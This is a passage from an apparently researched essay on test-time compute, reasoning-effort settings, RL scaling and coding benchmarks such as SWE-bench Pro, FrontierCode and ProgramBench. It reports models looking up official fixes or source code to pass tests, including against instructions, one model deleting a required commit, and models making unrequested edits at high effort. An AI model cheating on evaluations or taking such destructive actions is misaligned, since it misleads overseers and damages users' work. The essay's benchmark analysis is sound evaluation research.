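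Sun and colleagues' cost results are more convincing. They compared costs on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, so higher effort could not have improved the outcome. On SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol's average cost on these tasks rose from $0.27 at low effort to $1.24 at extra high. The model made about twice as many calls, and each call processed the growing session history again. In the worst case across all the models and benchmarks, the highest setting cost 42 times as much as the lowest.

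Turning thinking off didn't always save money either, because when an agent thinks a little before each action, it can avoid many unnecessary ones. With thinking off, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 21.5 calls on such tasks and cost 4.6 times as much as at low effort, where it averaged 5.4. The difference is smaller on CursorBench, where Gemini 4 Carbon costs $8.64 per task at low effort and $7.22 at medium, because it takes 127 steps at low effort and 83 at medium.

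Higher effort can also raise a score because the model searches harder for an existing answer. This happened on the original version of SWE-bench Pro, where the repository's history can include the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. After they removed the history and restricted network access, the model's score at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

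### Four explanations for declining scores

The best-tested explanation, which comes from Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark, is that the model does more than the task requires. The benchmark grades whether a project's maintainers would accept a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the grading can limit which files a model edits and how many lines it changes. A change that breaks an essential requirement scores zero, even if the program works.

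Anthropic confirms that Opus 5 does best on FrontierCode 1.1 at medium effort, scoring 53.4% on the 100 hardest tasks and 63.6% on the full set of 150. At higher settings, it tended to make extra changes, such as reorganising nearby code. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* describes an example from one of the benchmark's developers. The model fixed a problem at low effort by changing one character, but when it solved the same problem at extra high effort, it also rewrote 34 lines around it.

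Anthropic tested this explanation by adding a short instruction to stay within the scope of the task. Performance recovered on most of the affected tasks. This is good evidence that unrequested changes caused most of the decline, because Anthropic changed only the prompt. But Anthropic published only the scores without the instruction, so we don't know whether the curve with it would keep rising or level off. On CursorBench 4.0, the same model's score rises with each increase in effort, from 40.7% at low to 46.6% at maximum.

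The standard FrontierCode ranking would not show such a decline, because Lu and colleagues run each model five times at every effort setting but rank it by its score at its best setting. A user who assumes that the score comes from the maximum setting could pay more for worse code. Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

Another explanation is truncation. Strict token caps clearly lower mathematics scores, as the Qwen experiment with a 512-token limit showed, and an agent can hit a similar limit when it fills its context window. On *Argo-Bench*, all 65 runs that exhausted the window came from Qwen 3.8 Max, which has a shorter window than the other models. Its score fell from 26.3% at medium effort to 24.4% at high, but that drop is within the margin of error, so truncation is only a plausible cause. Rerunning the model with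 a longer window would test this explanation.

A model might also find the right answer and then abandon it, which researchers often call overthinking. Zhang's refinement procedure guards against this by keeping the earlier program when programs tie. Sun and colleagues describe a similar problem in GLM-5.2 on a repository cleanup task. At maximum effort, the model checked its work more, but it also rewrote the project's history and deleted a commit that the tests required, so it failed a task that it passed at lower effort.

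One pair of runs can't show that extra thinking caused the failure. A better test would be to stop a single long chain of thought at several points and make the model submit a program each time. Researchers could then count how often a correct program became incorrect and how often the reverse happened. If the two were equally common, the score would level off even though the model's programs kept switching between correct and incorrect.

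Finally, a model may act less when it thinks longer. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on 28 tasks that call for initiative. The model passed 52% of runs at its default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens but used its tools 54 times per run instead of 89. The drop in tool use could explain the lower score, though nobody has tested whether requiring more tool use would raise it. The six models in the study gained an average of 8.4 points on initiative at high effort, so the decline isn't a general effect of effort.

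### Thinking beyond the lengths seen in training

Most effort curves stop at the developer's highest setting, so they don't show what would happen with ten or a hundred times as much compute. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that the result depends on how much compute the model used per task during training. Suppose almost all of its training attempts used at most 100,000 tokens. One kind of model improves only until its thinking reaches about 100,000 tokens. Another keeps improving at a million tokens, although it never practiced at that length. Tillman calls this ability compute extrapolation.

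He sets the boundary at a level $N$ such that 99% of all training compute went to tasks that used no more than $N$ each. He doesn't use the longest training attempt because a model learns very little from one unusual task. He then describes extrapolation with two numbers. The first is the ceiling, the multiple of $N$ at which performance stops rising. If a model with an $N$ of 100,000 tokens improves until it uses 2 million, its ceiling is 20.

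The slope compares the gains beyond $N$ with the gains that the earlier trend would predict. If $f$ is a curve fitted to the results below $N$, then the slope $p$ at a larger amount of compute $x$ is the number that makes this equation match the measured performance:

$$\text{performance}(x) = f(N) + p\,[f(x) - f(N)]$$

Suppose a model scores 50% at 100,000 tokens and has been gaining 10 points with every tenfold increase. On that trend, it would score 60% at a million tokens. If it actually scores 55%, it has made half the predicted gain, so its slope is 0.5, and if it still scores 50%, its slope is 0. A model can have a high ceiling and a low slope, in which case extra thinking keeps helping but adds little for the tokens used.

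Tillman believes that early reasoning models such as o1 and R1 could barely extrapolate, and that AI companies began to master extrapolation only in the past year, perhaps only in some fields. He expects it to work best where a model can recognize partial progress, as in mathematics and computer security. He also expects it to improve as models get better at managing their context and working in teams.

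The evidence for the early limit is reasonably good. R1-Zero's performance jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of its training attempts. In the experiments with strict training limits on AIME problems, the model trained with a limit of about 4,000 tokens levelled off at a lower score than the one trained with a limit of about 8,000. Both results suggest the training limit restricted how much thinking the model could use.

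It is harder to show that newer models have escaped the limit. SWE-2.1's success rate keeps rising through six hours of work, but its training included tasks that lasted many hours, so six hours may be within the range it was trained on. In ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and documentation. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 passed 83% of the hidden tests after one session of up to a million tokens, and 93% after five sessions that each continued from the previous session's code. Anthropic doesn't say how long its training tasks were, so this work may also have been within the range Opus 5 was trained on.

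ProgramBench also provides no evidence that the newer model extrapolates better. The older Opus 4.8 improved by the same 10 points, from 80% to 90%. Both models were close enough to 100% by then that a difference between them could be missing from the scores.

Some kinds of test-time compute already extrapolated in 2022, when AlphaCode kept improving up to a million samples per problem. It could do this because each sample was an ordinary attempt and ordinary software filtered the results. Tillman's claim about timing makes more sense for methods that the model has to learn, such as a long chain of thought or coordination between agents. In Zhang's procedure, a single thread stopped improving at around 500,000 tokens per problem, while adding threads still helped.

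Developers could settle much of this by publishing effort curves together with their training budgets. Readers would need to know how RL compute was distributed across training tasks, so that they could mark $N$ on the curve and see whether it bends there. The total isn't enough, because a million short attempts can use as much compute as a thousand very long ones. The curve would need several runs per task, a context window large enough to rule out truncation, and tests that the model can't pass by looking up the answer.

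A controlled experiment would be better still. A developer could train two copies of a model on the same problems with the same total RL compute, limiting one to 50,000 tokens per attempt and the other to 200,000, and then test both at up to several million tokens. If each model stopped improving near its own training limit, that limit would be the likely cause. If both stopped improving at the same point, the cause would more likely be the tasks or the model's ability to check its own work, and raising the training limit would not fix it.

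## Do the gains carry over from contests to software engineering?

OpenAI's successive reasoning models improved at fixing real software about as steadily as they improved at contests. But the methods that raise contest scores don't all transfer equally well, because the work is different. A contest problem states the input, output and time limit, and its tests check what the statement asks for, while a bug report is often much vaguer. For example, one SWE-bench Verified task describes a single missing root in a function from SymPy, a Python mathematics library. The human fix dealt with three separate issues and the tests check all three, so a model that does only what the description asks will fail.

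Compute also goes into different activities in software engineering. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) classified the actions of four models as they tried to copy existing programs. Writing code made up 38–49% of the actions, running or inspecting the original program 23–34%, and reading files 13–16%. An agent's token count therefore includes a lot of text that the model read, so it is a poor measure of how long the model thought.

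### OpenAI's early results on software tasks

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* includes two tests of software work. The table compares the gains with those on Codeforces:

| Step | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified (points) | HackerRank Astra, pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 | +10.0 |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 | +3.0 |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 | Not reported |

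Scores in the first two columns rise in similar proportions. The step to o3 was 2.3 times as large as the first step on Codeforces and 2.8 times as large on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI used a specialised test-time strategy at the IOI but not on SWE-bench, so mass sampling can't explain the SWE-bench gain, though longer thinking or a better base model could.

OpenAI gave each model five tries to generate a candidate patch and counted the task as failed if none succeeded. It is unclear from the paper whether success meant passing the hidden tests or only producing a usable patch. The scores are closer to pass@5 than to pass@1 if it meant passing the tests, but close to ordinary single-attempt scores if it only meant producing a usable patch.

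Tools may also have affected the results. OpenAI had not trained o1-preview to run code or edit files, so it tested the model with Agentless, an open-source scaffold (the software that connects a model to a repository). The paper doesn't make clear whether o3 used the same scaffold. If o3 had better tools, they may account for some of the 22.8-point gain.

HackerRank Astra has 65 projects that involve several files and frameworks such as React and Django. It provides no public tests, so a system can't use such tests to filter its programs. On average, o1 solved 63.9% of the projects at the first attempt and passed 75.8% of the test cases. Its lead over o1-preview was about two projects, too small to show whether the further training helped with this kind of work.

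### Why newer benchmarks replaced them

SWE-bench Verified no longer separates the best models. Claude Opus 5 had the top score on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard as of September 2026, at 97.0%, and Vals AI has stopped testing new models on the benchmark.

That score is suspiciously high given OpenAI's audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found that 82 of these tasks (59.4%) had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. For example, one task's tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions. A model that fails only 15 of the benchmark's 500 tasks must pass at least 67 of the 82 flawed tasks.

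A strong model might guess some of the missing requirements from a project's conventions, but it may also have memorized them. On one task, GPT-5.2 supplied a parameter that the description didn't require, after recalling in its chain of thought roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as the replacement after only a few months, estimating in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

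### Rebuilding whole programs

Two newer benchmarks avoid vague bug reports by using a working program as the specification. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to rebuild one of 25 programs without seeing its source code. It can run the original with any input, read the documentation and test its own version on some of the official tests. Epoch AI hides an average of 34% of the tests and counts a task as solved only if every test passes.

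One of the programs, a bioinformatics toolkit called gotree, has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, which makes the model roughly 6 to 49 times faster if the engineer works 40 hours a week. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, so they missed the benchmark's standard for a solution. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

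At launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed the most complex tasks, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. Epoch AI's original study allowed 1 billion tokens per attempt for most programs, while its leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. Comparing the two sets of scores doesn't isolate the effect of the larger budget, because the selection of programs and programming languages also changed.

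ProgramBench applies the same idea to 200 programs, with a median of 8,635 lines of code and 770 tests. When Yang and colleagues tested nine models in May 2026, none fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 did best, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks, whereas it scored 56% on MirrorCode.

MirrorCode and ProgramBench differ in their conditions as well as their programs and tests. MirrorCode agents can check their work against some of the official tests, while ProgramBench agents have access to none. Opus 4.7 also used far less compute on ProgramBench, at an average of $3.81 per task. Yang and colleagues allowed up to six hours and 1,000 steps, but the models submitted before reaching either limit in 98.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 typically stopped after 17 commands. A larger budget wouldn't have helped unless something made the models keep working.

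Working longer didn't guarantee a better result either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made about five times as many calls as Opus 4.7 and cost seven times as much, but reached the 95% mark on only 1.6% of tasks. This compares two models, so it doesn't show what Opus 4.7 would have gained from more work. Anthropic's later evaluation of Opus 5 is better evidence that more work helps, because further sessions raised that model's share of tests passed from 83% to 93%.

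Both benchmarks use open-source programs that the models may have seen in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models solved some programs with no sign of it and failed some with signs of it, so memorisation probably doesn't explain most of the results. The more important limit is that both benchmarks specify each task exactly, so they measure how well agents handle long tasks but not how well they work out what a user wants.

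### Interaction as a third way to use compute

Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Interaction Scaling* that running code and reacting to the result is a third form of test-time scaling, alongside longer thinking and more samples. They reason that thinking and sampling use only the model's weights and the prompt, while a test result comes from outside the model.

They base this on the data-processing inequality, a result from information theory. If $X$ is the correct solution, $Y$ is what the weights and prompt contain about it, and $Z$ is anything the model writes using only $Y$, then

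$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, however long the model thinks, it can't end up with more information about the solution than it started with.

One experiment compared four methods at equal token budgets, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 15 hard coding tasks. One method was longer thinking, and another used the official tests as a perfect judge to choose the best of several samples. The other two ran the tests, gave the model the results and let it revise. Both methods without feedback levelled off, with the best-of-several method reaching 86.7% (13 of the 15 tasks). The feedback methods continued to improve, and one that used a separate reviewing step reached 100% in all three repetitions.

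In a typical recovery, the model's first program mishandled an edge case, such as the order of software version numbers. The model then received the failing input, the expected output and its program's output, and rewrote the faulty part.

The experiment gives interaction a large advantage because the same tests provided the feedback and determined the score. Best-of-several selection also used these tests, but only to pick a program, so the model never saw the expected outputs. The 13-point gap amounts to just two tasks, and a developer rarely has a complete test suite to show the model.

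The theoretical argument also proves less than it seems to. A program's code determines its output on a given input, so a model could in principle work out that output by thinking. Running the program saves effort and avoids mistakes, but adds no information in the formal sense. Seeing an expected output that the prompt didn't specify, or reading a new file, does add information. Li and Shi acknowledge that the inequality limits information, not the quality of the result, and that their case rests on the experiment.

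*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger and more realistic test. It evaluated six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on 100 SWE-bench Pro tasks and 86 Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents could run code throughout. After each submission, the agent received either confirmation only that its answer had been saved or feedback on whether it was correct. It then received an invitation to refine its solution or try another approach.

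| Change | SWE-bench Pro (points) | Terminal-Bench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the token limit above the usual maximum | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| Repeated submissions, without being told the result | +12.7 | +8.4 |
| Repeated submissions, told whether each is correct | +16.0 | +12.4 |
| Splitting the same tokens among ten separate runs | +2.8 | +6.3 |

Agents achieved most of the gain from resubmitting on SWE-bench Pro without any official verdict. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct. This could have inflated the gain, but they report that models on this benchmark generally kept a correct answer once they found one. This suggests that agents often submit too early and can find their own mistakes when prompted to look again.

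The first row understates the benefit of longer runs because the increases in the limit were small. On SWE-bench Pro, the limit rose from 16 million to 30 million tokens, and the gain was equivalent to about one point per tenfold increase. On Terminal-Bench, the limit rose from 7.3 million to 10 million, and the gain was equivalent to about nine points per tenfold increase, so longer runs were still helping there.

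Most runs on SWE-bench Pro did not need the extra tokens. When agents were told whether their answers were correct, 31% of runs ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same wrong answer, and only 0.3% ended because it ran out of tokens. Some of the tasks on which the model repeated itself may be among the benchmark's broken tasks, which no amount of compute would reliably solve.

### Reinforcement learning in a repository

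Reinforcement learning on repository tasks works much as it does on contest problems, but each rollout is a series of commands instead of a single answer. The training system sets up an isolated copy of the repository from before the human fix. The model writes a command, the system runs it and adds the output to the model's context, and the cycle repeats until the model submits a change. Tests then determine the reward. The update normally trains the model only on the tokens it wrote, not on the file contents and error messages it received.

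Sparse rewards may have held back NVIDIA's contest training, and they are likely to be a bigger problem in software engineering. A session can include hundreds of commands, and none of the models in Yang's tests rebuilt a whole program, so a pass-or-fail reward would have given them nothing to learn from.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* proposes program reconstruction as a training task because its many tests allow partial credit. If four rollouts pass 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the tests, the mean is 75% and their advantages are −0.15, −0.05, +0.05 and +0.15. The model can learn from these differences even though no rollout passed every test.

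Partial credit can also reward the wrong work. If 300 of a program's 770 tests check its help pages, a model can earn 39% of the reward by copying those pages. Vetto, which builds such tasks, therefore merges tests that check the same behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that a trivially wrong program passed 18.5% of automatically written tests on average, but 3.7% when they checked the tests' quality. They then removed the tests that such a program could still pass, but they warn that the share of tests passed still doesn't reliably show how much of a program works.

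Cognition's SWE-2 shows that this kind of training can produce strong software agents, but Cognition hasn't published a curve showing how performance on repository tasks changes with RL compute.

### When passing the tests is not solving the task

A model can pass tests by finding the official answer, by writing code that works only on the inputs it has seen, or by interfering with the grading. ProgramBench measured how often the first happens. Yang and colleagues gave four models internet access but told them not to cheat, and nine AI judges inspected each run. By majority vote, the judges found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had cheated on 36% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 on 21%, Gemini 3 Flash on 20% and GPT-5 mini on 1%. In most of the flagged runs, the model had looked up the source code.

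These rates come from testing, but training could make copying more common. Suppose that 3 of 16 rollouts copy the source and pass, one passes without copying, and 12 fail. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of +0.75, so three quarters of the positive advantage reinforces copying. Penalising copying would require detecting it reliably, but the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three models that cheated most.

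Removing the opportunity to cheat works better. Epoch AI blocks internet access, hides some of the tests and grades the finished code in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program. When it instructed agents to cheat, none of them succeeded. However, a model trained only in environments without internet access gets no practice at looking things up properly, which human engineers do all the time.

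Sealing the environment doesn't help when the tests are too weak. For 9.4% of the tasks in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, human reviewers chose weak tests as the main fault more often than any other option. When such tests determine the reward, a model can earn full reward for an incomplete fix without cheating. Overly strict tests, by contrast, give a correct fix no reward and favour models that guess an unstated function name.

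Tests also don't measure how the code is written. Even the models' solutions that passed at least 75% of ProgramBench's tests had a median of three files, compared with 15 in the originals. A single large file can work and still be hard for the next person to change.

### Which contest findings hold

The benefit of checking and repairing a program is the contest finding that carries over most clearly to software engineering. Doing so raised scores on SWE-bench Pro even without official feedback, whereas much of GenCorrect's gain on the IOI came in rounds that used official scores. This method may suit software work especially well because a repository usually has tests, error messages and working code to learn from.

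Mass sampling transfers less well. Ten shorter runs beat one long run by only 2.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, even with a perfect judge choosing among them, and newer models generally gained less from the split than older ones. An agent has to reread much of the same code in each run, while a contest program can be written from a one-page problem statement. Combining different models may be more useful, though someone would still have to recognise the best solution. On a Snorkel AI (2026) benchmark that counts "tasteful" solutions, the three leading models each succeeded on 33 tasks, and there were 55 tasks on which at least one of the three succeeded.

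Longer thinking helps with software too, as the effort curves for CursorBench show, but tests may miss part of the benefit. On another benchmark from Snorkel AI, which tracks code quality as a project grows, GPT-6 Astra's strict solve rate rose from 14.8% at medium effort to 16.3% at extra high, at nearly three times the cost, but the benchmark's measure of code bloat fell from 0.70 to 0.56. The two runs used different versions of the agent software, so effort may not explain the whole difference. However, on FrontierCode, Opus 5 made more unrequested changes at higher effort.

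The evidence is weakest on reinforcement learning. Models trained with more of it do better on repository work, but they also differ in their base models, tools and thinking time. To separate these effects, a developer could save checkpoints of one model after 1, 4 and 16 units of RL compute on repository tasks, then test each with 1, 4 and 16 million tokens per task, keeping the scaffold and tools the same. The tasks should come from private repositories, with the later history removed, and maintainers should review the changes and run hidden tests.

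If extra training raised scores by the same amount at every token budget, training and budget would contribute independently. If it helped mostly at 16 million tokens, they would be complements, as the fourth view predicts. Agents that stop early would need a prompt to continue, or the larger budgets would go unused. Further runs could keep the token budget fixed but limit how often the agent can execute code, to separate the effect of interaction from that of thinking.

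Running each of the nine combinations five times on 100 tasks would take 4,500 runs. At Opus 4.7's average cost on ProgramBench, those runs would cost about $17,000. If every task were as expensive as gotree, they would cost about $1.1 million.

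## How should compute be divided between training and use?

A developer who wants higher coding scores can pay for more reinforcement learning or let the model think longer on each problem. The better choice depends on how fast scores rise with each kind of compute. It also depends on how many problems people will give the model, because the developer pays for training once but pays for thinking on every problem.

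### A curve for the returns to RL

Khatri and colleagues measured the returns to RL in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They fitted each training run with an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ units of RL compute, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling that the model approaches with unlimited RL. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

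Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 60%, with $C_{\text{mid}}$ at 2,000 GPU-hours and $B$ at 2. After 2,000 hours it has made half the 40-point gain and scores 40%. After 8,000 hours, $C_{\text{mid}}/C$ is a quarter and its square is a sixteenth, so the model has made 1/1.0625, or 94%, of the gain and scores about 58%. Another fourfold increase, to 32,000 hours, adds only about two points.

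In the largest run, Khatri's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. The fit gave a ceiling of 64.5%. A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, gave an implausible 100% when fitted to the same data.

This is good evidence that developers can tell early whether a run is worth continuing. But extrapolating from half a run to the full run only doubles the compute, and a developer planning the next model may want to predict the effect of ten times more. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, so the curve predicts progress on familiar kinds of problems.

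The ceiling depends on the training recipe, sometimes on details that look minor. RL systems usually generate rollouts with one program and update the model with another, and the two round numbers differently. The update uses the ratio of the probabilities the two programs give the same token, so small rounding errors can distort the update. When Khatri's team computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 52% to 61%. Repeated runs of one recipe differed by less than two points, so chance doesn't explain the increase.

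The same fix made little difference once the team had made all its other improvements, at least for the 8-billion-parameter model. Most individual changes to the final recipe, ScaleRL, had more effect on how quickly the model approached its performance ceiling than on the ceiling itself. Model size had a larger effect. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute and had a much higher ceiling.

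The study included code in one run, which trained a model on mathematics and programming problems together. Khatri's team fitted a separate curve for each subject, and both predictions held when they extended the run. The S-shaped curve therefore seems to fit contest-style code as well, though the team calls this result preliminary and did not test repository work.

### When a straight line fits as well

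Many RL runs stop long before they reach a ceiling, so some researchers fit a simpler log-linear trend:

$$R_C = R_{\text{ref}} + b\,\log_{10}(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

$R_{\text{ref}}$ is the score at a chosen amount of compute, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and $b$ is the number of points the model gains with each tenfold increase in compute.

Over a short range, the two formulas are hard to tell apart. In the example above, a straight line that matches the S-curve at 2,000 GPU-hours has a slope of about 46 points per tenfold increase in GPU-hours. At 2,600 hours, both formulas give 45%. At 8,000 hours, the straight line gives 68%, which is ten points too high and above the model's ceiling.

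Cheng and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with and without code, and compared the two formulas on these runs. They fitted both formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. Both formulas matched the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line, while the average score of the model trained on both subjects began to level off, as the S-curve predicted.

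Predictions were less reliable for coding benchmarks than for mathematics benchmarks. Code may be harder to predict, or the set-up may be the cause. One of the models was trained on no coding problems, and the other was trained on far fewer coding problems than mathematics problems. Khatri's joint run was tested on held-out problems like those in its training set, which makes prediction easier. A long run trained mainly on code and tested on new coding benchmarks would show which explanation is right.

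### Dividing compute within a training run

A total for RL compute leaves open how a developer should use it. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, divide the number of rollouts in a run into three factors:

$$C = B_p \times n \times M$$

$B_p$ is the number of problems in each update, $n$ is the number of rollouts per problem, and $M$ is the number of updates. In about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments on mathematics, performance with a small $n$ improved faster at first but levelled off sooner. The best $n$ therefore rose with the compute budget, though it eventually stopped rising. On an easier set of problems, 512 rollouts per problem did as well as 2,048.

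Large groups of rollouts help with hard problems because they are more likely to contain a correct answer. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 contains a correct answer 15% of the time, and a group of 512 almost always does. On easier problems, a large group mainly gives a more accurate average to compare each rollout with.

Khatri's team found that the number of rollouts per problem hardly mattered, but they tried only 8 to 32 and changed the number of problems to keep the total number of rollouts constant. Their result doesn't rule out a benefit from several hundred rollouts per problem in a much larger run.

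Grading can also take up a large part of the budget. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, separately count the compute used to generate rollouts, update the model and judge the results. When simple rules determined the reward, the runs with the highest reward used about 72% of their compute for updates. When a second neural network graded the reasoning, that share fell to about 44%, partly because the grader used some of the compute.

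These percentages can't be applied directly to training a coding model. The experiments used small models, mathematics problems and only two rollouts per problem, and the best accuracies under different rewards differed little, ranging from 69.8% to 71.4%. Coding rewards also come mostly from running tests, which takes machine time not included in a count of the model's own operations.

### When extra training pays for itself

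Suppose that extra training lets a model reach the same score with less thinking. Let $F$ be the compute for the extra training, $s$ the compute saved on each query, and $Q$ the number of queries over the model's life. The total saving is $sQ$, so the training pays for itself when

$$F < sQ, \quad\text{or}\quad Q > F/s$$

Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If extra training shortens the average answer from 30,000 tokens to 10,000, it saves 4 × 10^15 FLOP per query. If that training takes 4 × 10^24 FLOP, the model must answer a billion queries to save as much compute as the training used. A service with ten million queries a day would reach that number in 100 days, while a company with 10,000 queries a day would need about 270 years.

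The same number of operations can cost more in RL than in pretraining. In its estimates of company spending, Epoch AI assumes that RL uses 5–20% of a chip's theoretical capacity and pretraining 15–35%, because RL consists largely of generating text, which uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of those ranges, each operation takes twice as much chip time in RL as in pretraining. Developers would therefore do better to calculate the break-even point in GPU-hours or dollars than in operations.

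The calculation also assumes that people use the improvement to save tokens. If they keep the long answers to get higher scores, $s$ is zero, and the developer has to decide what the extra accuracy is worth. If training makes a model write more, as it did with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, $s$ is negative unless users limit the length.

The break-even test applies to one particular increase in training. To find the best split overall, suppose that the score rises by $b$ points with each tenfold increase in RL compute and by $d$ points with each tenfold increase in thinking. Let $C$ be the RL compute and $U$ the compute for thinking across all queries. Raising either by 1% gains points in proportion to its slope and costs an amount in proportion to its current size. At the cheapest split, both give the same gain per unit of compute:

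$$\frac{b}{C} = \frac{d}{U}, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{U}{C} = \frac{d}{b}$$

If the slope for thinking is twice the slope for RL, as Ord estimates, lifetime thinking should get twice as much compute as RL. If the slopes are equal, the two should get the same amount. RL's best share of the combined total is then between a third and a half, so a large uncertainty about the slopes makes the split only moderately uncertain.

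For example, if Ord's ratio holds, a developer who used 10^25 FLOP for RL should plan to use 2 × 10^25 FLOP for thinking. With the 100-billion-parameter model above, that allows 10,000 tokens per query for ten billion queries, or 1,000 for a hundred billion. If users need more than 1,000 tokens per query in the second case, the developer should have done more RL.

A very large increase in training can go past the best split between training and use. By Ord's estimate, ten times more RL lets users cut the model's thinking to about a third. This adds nine times the original RL compute and saves two thirds of the thinking, so it lowers total compute only if thinking over the model's lifetime would otherwise have used more than 13.5 times the original RL compute. The next tenfold increase adds ten times as much compute and saves a third as much, so the model must be used about 30 times as much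 before the savings exceed the added training compute.

These rules leave out the compute already used for pretraining and rely on linear trends, which fail near a performance ceiling. They also assume that RL gives the same gain at every thinking length. Some of the coding results suggest that RL and thinking are complements, meaning that more of one increases the gain from the other. If so, the two slopes change as RL compute and thinking time increase.

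### When RL stops being cheap

Ord argues that developers got their early gains from RL almost for free because pretraining accounted for nearly all of the training cost. If RL compute equals a fraction $r$ of pretraining compute, then ten times more RL multiplies the total by

$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute as a share of pretraining compute | Effect of ten times more RL on total training compute |
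|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times as much |
| 10% | 1.8 times as much |
| 100% | 5.5 times as much |

Ord uses figures close to the first row to illustrate the step from o1 to o3, a tenfold increase in RL compute. If that step raised total training compute by only about 9% and helped as much as tripling the length of every answer, it was a very efficient use of compute. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by 5.5, and further tenfold increases multiply it by nearly ten.

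A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached that point. In October 2025, Ord estimated that RL compute had grown about a millionfold across the industry while the total cost of training had at most doubled. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million, which no developer could afford. He expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 before further growth became expensive.

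Epoch AI had made a similar prediction. RL compute could grow tenfold every few months while it was small, but once it reached the scale of a whole training run, it could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year.

Ord's arithmetic is sound, but it shows a limit only on the growth of RL compute, and coding performance can still improve. OpenAI's models won both divisions of the AtCoder finals nine months after Ord made this argument. Better training problems and algorithms can raise scores without a matching increase in compute, and developers can also choose to pay for more of it.

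### The falling price of a fixed capability

Ord also worries about the recurring cost of thinking. He points out that frontier developers already spend more running models than training them.

Epoch AI replies that this burden shrinks over time. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, because developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more briefly, and run them on better chips with more efficient software. GPT-5.2 needed fewer tokens than o4-mini to score 27% on FrontierMath, which cut the cost of that score to about a third in eight months, even though each token cost more. At that rate, the cost would fall about fivefold in a year, which is at the low end of Epoch AI's range.

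Under the fastest version of this trend, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it costs $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow. Very small models may never become good general agents, and models that learn by imitation tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, so the measured fall in cost could be larger than the real one.

Falling prices also weaken the case for extra training, because training saves less money per query if queries will soon be cheap anyway. If the saving per query falls tenfold each year and the number of queries stays constant, the total saving can never exceed about five months of savings at the release-day rate. If it falls fivefold each year, the limit is about seven and a half months.

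In the earlier example, the extra training paid for itself after 100 days at ten million queries a day. With these price falls, it would take about 130 to 160 days. At five million queries a day, it would take about 16 months with a fivefold fall and would never pay for itself with a tenfold fall. This calculation somewhat understates the value of the extra training, because part of the price fall comes from the kind of training the developer is considering, and because successful services usually gain users.

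Ord and Epoch AI describe different customers. A customer who needs last year's coding ability can wait for it to become cheap, but one who always wants the best available result keeps paying for the longest thinking, because each new model can do tasks that no other model can do at that price.

### What share RL takes today

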